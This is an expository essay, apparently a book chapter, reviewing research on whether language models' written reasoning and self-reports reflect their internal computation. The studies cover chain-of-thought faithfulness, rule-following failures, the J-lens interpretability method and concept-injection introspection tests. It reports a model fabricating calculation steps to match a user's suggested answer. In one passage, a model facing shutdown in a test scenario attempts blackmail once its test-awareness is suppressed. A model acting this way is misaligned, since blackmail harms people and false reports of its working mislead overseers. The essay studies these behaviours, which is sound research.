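A model that answers "95" immediately and then describes carrying the 1 is giving a false report. The same description may be true if the model writes it before answering. Once the model has written "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1", that text is part of its input. When it gets to the tens digits, attention can bring in the carried 1 from the text, and the model can add it to 3 and 5. If it does, the model is using the column method, and the sentence about carrying both describes the method and helps carry it out, much as the online shop's delivery policy both describes what the shop does and helps to cause it.

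However, the text leaves out the machinery that carries out each step. The model still has to work out that 6 + 9 is 15 within a single run, perhaps with circles or an addition-table feature. The written method organises this machinery at a higher level.

A model's written reasoning may play no part in producing its answer, because the model might settle on the answer while reading the problem and then write steps that lead to it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained probes to read the values of A and B at every point in the text. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write its reasoning, the best probe read A correctly 18% of the time and B about half the time. Once the model was writing, both figures rose to at least 97%. Eight other models showed the same pattern,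 so none of the nine appeared to have the answer in advance.

The researchers also inserted some of the activations saved from one problem into the model's run on another, for example from a problem whose answer was 7 into a run on a problem whose answer was 6. Replacing the activations for the written steps could change the final answer, and the last few steps had the most influence. Once the model had written its steps, replacing the activations for the original problem did not change the answer.

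Kudo and colleagues call this reasoning faithful, meaning that the answer depends on it. Their result applies most clearly to problems that a model can't solve in one run. They also gave each model three worked examples, so the models were following a format that suits the task. A model that can answer at once has less need for written steps and may write them without using them.

### Real and invented working

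Lindsey and colleagues compared three pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The traced features showed that it computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used that to write 0.8. When a user suggested a wrong final answer, the model sometimes wavered but always returned to the correct one.

Another problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model has no direct way to compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one.

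In the last case, the model again needed the cosine of 23,423, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Because the final step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as though it had calculated the cosine. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer.

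This invented step would probably pass a test of whether the answer depends on the text. The model wrote 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5, so changing the 0.8 to 0.6 might well change the result to 3. But the text gives a false account of where the 0.8 came from. To show that a written step is a true account, researchers therefore have to find out what produced it as well as whether it affects the answer.

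### Calculating the best choice and choosing something else

The reverse failure is to state a rule correctly but not follow it. A model might fail to recall the rule when it is needed. It might recall the rule, but something else might determine what it does. Or it might apply the rule incorrectly. Ryle's chess pupil could have failed in any of these ways.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a player presses one of several buttons each turn. Each button gives rewards that vary around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The button with the best results so far is a safe choice, but one the player has hardly tried may have a higher average.

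A well-known rule for this game is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each button a score, and the player presses the button with the highest score. In a common version, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button. Suppose that after ten presses, a player has pressed red nine times for an average of 0.5, and blue once for 0.3. Red scores 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22 and blue scores 0.3 + 2.15 = 2.45, so the rule chooses blue. Any button that the player has never pressed comes before both.

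Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, played 64 games of 50 turns with instructions to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. It correctly calculated which button to press in 87% of its turns. In those turns, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

The model recalled the rule, its arithmetic was usually good enough, and pressing a button takes only a word or two. The failure was therefore in selection, since the model had written out the rule's result but something else determined its choice. Other results suggest this was a tendency to avoid buttons it hadn't tried. In games with ten buttons, it tried only about 65% of them without special instructions. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB,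 so it could apparently choose well among buttons it knew.

Training on the game itself helped more than stating the rule. Schmied and colleagues rewarded smaller Gemma 2 models for doing well, which led them to try more buttons and earn more. In one experiment, an extra reward for pressing new buttons raised the share of buttons a model tried from 50% to 70%.

### Telling a model where it is weak

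A description of the model itself can also fail to affect its behaviour. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured how well 16 models did in eight subjects, then gave them tasks that each combined two subjects. The models could hand over difficult parts or use tools. Wang counted how often a model went ahead on its own in one of its weak subjects and got the answer wrong, which happened in 60% of cases on average. Giving the models their scores from the earlier tests made no significant difference.

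The scores were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them. The models may not have recognised which parts of a task belonged to their weak subjects, or they may have recognised them and attempted them anyway. When an outside program used the scores to decide which parts a model could attempt alone, the failure rate fell to 14%. Part of this drop comes from how Wang counted failures, since an answer that a model never gives can't be a failure. Still, the scores made little difference when the model only read them, and more when a program acted on them.

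### Naming a strategy and applying it

The failure is harder to locate when a task needs difficult calculations. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, on problems about market location. In one version, two cafés in a seaside resort choose where to open and what to charge. Each tourist goes to the café with the lower total cost, which is the price plus a walking cost that rises with the square of the distance. The cafés do better at opposite corners, because close neighbours have to undercut each other, although many people would expect them to move towards the middle, where the customers are.

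Three of the eight problems asked the tested model to work out something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from prices and sales. For these three, another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer named the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. Singh collected 27 answers from each tested model for each way of asking.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini named the right principle in 8 of 27 answers and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini named it in 10 and applied it correctly in 5. Singh then asked the models to state the principles, make predictions, and then decide. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini named the right principle in 7 answers and applied it correctly in 7. Singh reports that the gap between stating and doing closed to zero, but the paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers in 27.

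The two figures are compatible if the table counts answers that named the principle but failed to apply it. In that case, only 3 answers both named the principle and applied it correctly, while 4 only named it and 4 only applied it. The equal totals would not show that these 8 answers got just one part right. The improvement is also small, with two more correct applications and three fewer correctly named principles.

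GPT-4.1-mini's most common problem was recall, since it didn't name the principle in 19 of its 27 answers. In the other 8, it may have set the principle aside or tried to apply it and got the mathematics wrong, and a single mark for correct application doesn't show which. GPT-5-mini gave a clearer example on another problem, where it had to decide from sales data whether walking costs rose in proportion to distance or to the square of distance. According to Singh, it ran the right check but drew the wrong conclusion. Its reasoning averaged 5.9 out of 10, and its conclusions averaged 3.6.

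### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known case of a model failing to follow a rule involves the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

The rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi is short. To move three disks from the left peg to the right, the player moves the top two to the middle peg, moves the largest to the right peg, and then moves the other two onto it. The player moves each pair by the same method, which also works for taller stacks. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

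*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) reported that models trained to reason in writing stopped being able to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle once it had enough disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost perfectly with five disks but began to fail at about eight. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

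The models were given the method, so a failure to recall it can't explain this result. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test measured the ability to write out very long lists. In preliminary trials, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, were instead asked to write a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

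The objection is clearly right for the largest stacks. The Apple researchers allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens, which is less than two per move for fifteen disks but about 250 per move for eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test and found that no answer was cut short, yet Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still failed beyond roughly seven or eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution, but this flaw doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved for any number of disks.

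Writing the program and listing the moves test different abilities. A program describes the method, and a computer runs it. To list the moves, the model must carry out the method itself, keeping track of every disk and applying the same rule hundreds of times. The models could state the rule precisely enough for a computer to run, but they could not reliably follow it themselves.

Even a fairly reliable interpreter will fail on a long enough task. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all *n* moves right is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, it will solve five disks 73% of the time but eight disks only 8% of the time. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse from a system that follows the right rule but occasionally makes a mistake.

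Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, instead treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they assume that a model genuinely using an algorithm would get worse gradually as puzzles grew. But the formula above, which they also give, predicts an abrupt collapse for any fixed error rate. However, the Apple researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A fixed error rate doesn't explain why the model would go wrong sooner on the longer puzzle, although chance could produce such a result in a few attempts.

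### Choosing a move and carrying it out

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and asked for both the next move and the position it would lead to. They could then tell whether a model had chosen the wrong move or had chosen the right move but got the new position wrong. A list of moves alone doesn't show which of these errors happened at each step.

OpenAI's o4-mini had a correct strategy for two puzzles but made different kinds of mistakes on them. On the Tower of Hanoi, most of its mistakes were wrong choices of move, as it didn't always work out what the strategy in its prompt required next. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones, its mistakes usually came after it had chosen a good move. It then wrote the new position incorrectly, typically by leaving one piece out of a long row of the same colour.

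Which remedy works depends on the kind of mistake. If a model makes occasional random slips, asking it several times and taking the most common answer will remove most of them. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a version of this method, with a separate vote on each step, to complete a Tower of Hanoi task of about a million steps without an error. Voting worked less well on large versions of Checkers Jumping, because at a few positions o4-mini gave a wrong answer more than half the time, and adding votes there only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

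Pushkin and Abbé got past these positions by having the model predict several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and by combining its predictions from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of attempts. GPT-5.2, a newer model, solved it with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of attempts.

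Newer models still have some of this problem. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. They reported that accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than half beyond a certain size. Both studies appeared in spring 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so the exact sizes at which models failed are probably out of date. The methods that worked best also changed the model's task. The model applied the strategy to a few moves at a time, while ordinary software tracked the position, decided what the model would see next and counted the votes.

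## What a model can report and what it does automatically

Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it adds suggests that some of what happens inside a model does not appear in its reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, investigates which internal contents a model can put into words and what else depends on them. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

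### The Jacobian lens

Slightly raising one of the numbers in the residual stream halfway through the network makes some words more likely, either as the next word or later in the text. The effect depends on the prompt, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts.

For example, raising one number in the vector by 0.1 might raise the score for "spider" by 0.4 in one prompt, by 0.2 in another, and not at all in a third. Per unit, the effects are 4, 2 and 0, which average 2. If that number is 3 in some new text, it contributes about 2 × 3 = 6 to the score for "spider". Adding the contributions of all the numbers gives the total score for "spider", and repeating this for every token gives a ranked list of words. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

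In symbols, the average effects for layer *l* are

*J*(*l*) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, *h*(final, *t*′) is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one, and E is the average over positions and prompts. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. To read a new vector *h*, the researchers compute

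lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*l*) · *h*)).

*W* is the model's own table for turning the last vector into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging filters out patterns that lead to a word only in one unusual context. Including later words matters because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of three commentaries invited by Anthropic. When a text mentions Michael Jordan, the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but the model already retrieves basketball in case something later depends on it. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to the middle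 layers, where it is less reliable.

The J-lens can detect content that appears nowhere in the output. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens mostly produces noise.

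Each token has its own direction in the activations at each layer. The J-space consists of the patterns made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually up to 25. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were active at a time. They explained at most 10% of the variance in activations across positions, so most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space.

Twenty-five active words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of the words are related. After the model had read only the word "shark", for example, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

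### Swapping one concept for another

A word in the lens might only reflect a decision the model makes elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which shows the score but doesn't affect the game. To test this, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They replaced the activity along the "Soccer" direction with equal activity along the "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby".

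Most of what a model represents about rugby lies outside the J-space, and that part might influence the report just as much. To test this, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about rugby", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also held the relevant J-space activity at its original values. The remainder's small effect on the report therefore came through the J-space.

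The top-five standard is fairly loose, because the new word need not be the model's actual answer. The result also follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's output. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect reasoning that never appears in that output.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions and counted a swap as successful only if the expected new answer became the model's top choice. The swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

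Swapping the intermediate concept, such as replacing "spider" with "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and uses it to find the number. The direction for "spider" might instead resemble the direction for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also brings in some of "6", but then both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

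Evans's test for tacit knowledge requires a single inner state to help explain many different abilities. The researchers came close to this test when they replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model's answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They repeated the experiment with countries, months, animals and numbers, using 16 kinds of question. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form the lens doesn't capture.

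### A passage that stays Spanish

The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that did not name its language, and various tasks to go with it. They swapped the activity for "Spanish" with the activity for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
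| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers almost always changed to match the swap when it had to name the language or draw a conclusion from it. The swap had little effect when the model had to continue the passage or detect the foreign sentence.

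The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks. So when the model continues the passage, the label is present but apparently unused, much like the sum with an outgoing weight of zero in the small network. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes two routes for using the same fact, one for processing the language automatically and another for reporting it and reasoning with it. The swap disrupts only the second route.

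The passage still contained Spanish words after the swap, and the model may have used them to continue it. It could have used them to name the language too, but it followed the altered label instead. This difference is good evidence that the two tasks use different information inside the model.

The result for the French sentence is harder to interpret because the operation exchanges the strengths of the two labels. If both "Spanish" and "French" were active because the passage contained both languages, both would still be active afterwards. The model could then compare the labels and correctly conclude that the passage switches language.

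Another experiment used passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such a passage in the same format, a model has to keep track of the number of characters in a line. The researchers compared three tasks, and in each they tried replacing any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position:

- **Continuing the passage:** Sonnet 4.5 broke the line at about the right place. The lens showed no numbers, and the swap did not move the line break.
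- **Stating the length of the line:** The model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. After the swap, it answered "65".
- **Giving the first letter of that number:** The model answered "F", for forty-six. Numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained none. After the swap, it answered "S".

The pattern held across 11 passages. But when the model was just continuing the text, the J-space contained almost nothing to swap, so the unchanged line break is weaker evidence than the Spanish result. Swaps also worked worst for numbers, and the model may have held the count in a form that the lens can't read.

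The information a model uses to place line breaks looks like one of Stich's subdoxastic states, except that a question can apparently make it available for report and reasoning. Similarly, when a passage needed an adjective next, the model supplied one without the word "adjective" appearing in the lens, but the word appeared when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next.

We don't know whether the reported 46 comes from the count that places the line breaks or from a separate count the model makes to answer the question. Researchers could find out by altering the count that places the line breaks and asking for the length again. If the reported length changed to match, the line-breaking process would be causally affecting the model's description.

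The Spanish experiment tests the opposite direction, from description to process. Changing the label changes what the model states and infers, but the model still writes Spanish as before. However, the label describes the passage, while Yudkowsky's example was a belief about how sight works. A closer test, which the Anthropic experiments did not include, would target a model's belief about how it adds. Researchers could try to replace the content behind "I carried the 1" with another method, then check whether the model still added the same way.

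### Suppressing the J-space

To see what a model can do without the J-space, the researchers zeroed the activity along the ten most active lens directions at each position, over a range of layers. They did not change directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the intervention would affect its reasoning more than its output.

Researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Even with the widest range of layers suppressed, it did about as well as it did with none suppressed on multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, and extracting answers from a passage. Its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero. On analogies, trivia questions, summaries, translation and sonnets, it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

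The researchers describe the unimpaired tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as requiring flexible reasoning. But in all the unimpaired tasks, the model could choose from a few options or copy from a text, while most of the impaired tasks required it to produce something that wasn't in the prompt. Answering a trivia question often takes only one act of recall, yet performance on trivia fell, while performance on multiple-choice questions did not. The researchers say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing it. But then the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition.

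Suppression reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. This is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' finding that models compute the steps as they write.

A narrower suppression made the model worse at avoiding an obvious answer. One passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the researchers asked the model to name either the country this implied or a different one. After they removed the implied country from the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name that country when asked, but it was about five times as likely to name it when asked for a different one.

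The J-space can also hold a judgement about the model's own situation. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Normally the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, and in 71% it stated in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model mentioned a test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its belief that the situation was artificial had apparently contributed to its good behaviour, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most trials. Nanda cautions that removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing the words, and what it writes affects what it does next.

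### Comparison with the human mind

The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes running in parallel, most of them unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which makes it available to all of these processes.

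The J-space has some of these features. The model's MLP layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, as one would expect if many parts of the network read them. The researchers also gave the model artificial inputs that mixed two countries in varying proportions. The activations reflected the mixture in the early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they mostly settled on one country or the other. Neuroscientists report a comparable sudden shift in the brain, called ignition, when a person becomes aware of something.

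Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, called the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but their commentary also listed differences between the brain and the model. Brain activity circulates in loops that can sustain a thought, while a transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but in the model the same units carry both J-space and other information. They also noted that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, though the lens probably counts several words for the same idea separately.

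Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, divided the paper's conclusion into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace of the kind the theory describes, connecting specialised modules. Butlin and colleagues found the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. They noted that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later processing, which could explain why so many parts of the network respond to them. The paper itself does not claim to have found separate modules.

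The separation between naming Spanish and writing it requires only the weakest claim. On the separate question of whether any of this involves subjective experience, Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain and the Anthropic researchers take no position. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something consists in its entering the workspace, but they advise caution in comparing Claude with people because it has no body and no lasting memory of events.

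### Tests on other models

Nanda's team repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and experiments on concepts shared between languages worked. The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because the team made mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. So for Qwen, the swaps don't rule out the objection that the intermediate concept already contains part of the answer. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, because the model may link pairs such as France and Paris directly. He is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and sees the J-space as an approximation of it.

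*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested the same Qwen model and two smaller models that run the same layers repeatedly. Qwen came close to Claude on two kinds of swap. Replacing one concept across many kinds of question worked in 42% of 192 trials, and replacing the intermediate concept in two-step questions worked in 52%.

In Wang and Reid's language test, the name of the passage's language was readable in Qwen when the task made it relevant, but not when it was incidental. In Claude, the name was about equally readable in every task, but the model used it in only some of them. Wang and Reid's score measures only when the name is readable, so it doesn't show whether Qwen would keep writing Spanish if that name were swapped for another.

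Wang and Reid also argue that the J-lens cannot detect information a model holds but is not currently using to choose its next word. This seems too strong, because the lens uses average effects calculated in advance from other texts. It can therefore detect a concept that has no influence on the present sentence, as it did with "orange" while Claude copied the line about a painting. The lens is more likely to miss information stored along directions that rarely affect the model's words in any context.

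Other work also suggests that the lens favours certain kinds of content. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), it mixes predictions of words about to appear with a few concepts that have longer-lasting effects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that in open models it picks out features that change slowly over the text and strongly affect the output. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that on a much smaller model from 2019, the J-lens ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Fitting the lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The Anthropic researchers do not know whether small models have a J-space.

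The lens can only show concepts that have their own token, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda's team found these tokens active at ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognise puns and wordplay. An English vocabulary has no single token for that phrase, so the lens might miss similar activity in other models.

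The lens also lists words without showing how they fit together, the same limitation Chalmers pointed out in features. "Spanish" could be active because the passage is in Spanish, or because the model has considered that possibility and rejected it. The swaps are better evidence of a belief than the word alone, because when "French" replaces "Spanish", the model names French and draws several correct conclusions from it.

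### Words about the model's own activity

Some words in the lens seem to describe what the model is doing. While Claude was concentrating on citrus fruits, the lens also showed "thinking" and "imagery". When the model described its own stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten words at 58% of the positions and layers examined.

Suppressing part of the J-space made these self-descriptions flatter and more mechanical, though still fluent. But it had the same effect when the model described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to support language about experience in general, so the result doesn't show that the model's self-descriptions depend on its own states.

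The researchers also told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about various concepts while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, but neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. When the base model, not yet trained as an assistant, was told not to think about the concept, the figures were 17% and 30% respectively.

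The researchers tentatively suggest that the model may have been registering its own failure. They acknowledge that the instruction itself could have produced the words, perhaps because being told not to think of something suggests that one will fail. The model almost always failed, so there were hardly any successful trials to compare. An easier task, at which the model sometimes succeeded, would show whether "damn" appears mainly when it fails.

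## Whether a model's reports about itself come from its own processing

People often give the wrong reasons for their own choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what causes such behaviour, without having observed the cause. A language model seems to do much the same when it says it carried a 1 in an addition but didn't.

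A shopper who is wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings may still be right that they are thinking about stockings, or that they usually choose quickly. A model's self-reports can also be about different things, and each kind of report needs its own test.

| The report is about | Example | If the report is introspection, it should change when researchers |
|---|---|---|
| a content active now | "I am thinking about bread" | add or remove activity that represents bread |
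| the process behind an answer | "I carried the 1" | make the model add in a different way |
| a lasting tendency | "I tend to take risks" | change how the model chooses |

### What a report has to satisfy

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposed four criteria for introspective awareness. Suppose a model reports that it is thinking about bread.

- **Accuracy:** activity representing bread is present in the model.
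- **Grounding:** the report depends on that activity, so the model would have reported something else without it.
- **Internality:** the dependence runs inside the model. A model that has already written three sentences about loaves, and infers from them that it must be thinking about bread, does not qualify.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers internally that it has a thought about bread, before or while it reports this. Without this criterion, a model could begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and then complete the sentence with "bread" because that word happened to be the most likely.

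A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer may only be repeating something it learned in training. In that case, its report is accurate but not grounded. A report is grounded when the process it describes causes the model to give it, which is one half of a causal connection between process and description.

Many researchers also require privileged access, meaning that the report uses information an outside observer could not get from the same text. Some tests fail to check this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who used a probe trained to detect ethical violations to sort a model's activations into two groups. They then asked the model to predict which group its activations for each new sentence would fall into. The sentences described actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates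 her. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the groups well, but anyone could do so by judging the actions, without knowing anything about Llama's activations. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer matched a moral judgement, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. For the concept "bread", the experiment works as follows:

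1. The model reads "Tell me about bread." The researcher records its activations just before the reply and subtracts the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half of the trials. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
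3. On injection trials, the researcher multiplies the bread vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.
4. Another model grades the reply. A success has to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning bread, and name the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent Anthropic model Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials.

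These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". In 100 trials, half of them with an injection, a model that reports 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm would answer "yes" 10 times and be right every time. It would answer "no" 90 times and be right in 50 of them, or 56%, which is only slightly better than chance.

Lindsey asked the model for a yes or no because the injected bread activity makes the word "bread" more likely but gives the model no obvious reason to say "yes". Lindsey also checked whether the injection makes the model agree with anything, but the same vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might also claim to detect a thought because that lets it talk about bread, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded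 in 18% of 50 trials.

Most injections produced no introspective report, even when they clearly affected the reply. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In other cases it wrote the concept first and then remarked that the word was odd, which fails the criterion of internality. Successful replies often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that the experiment supports only the model's claims that it detected a thought and which concept the thought was about.

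Lindsey also tested reports about intentions by inserting an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's own previous answer and then asking whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for that word to the activations preceding the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was identical both times, so the report must have depended on the earlier activations. But it was wrong about what had caused the answer, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

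### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Detecting an injected thought and naming it may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). At its best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9%. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9%, and its rate of correct naming peaked at 13.9%, at a different layer.

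Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the concept, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial information about the concept, we would expect some wrong guesses to be close, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent the content.

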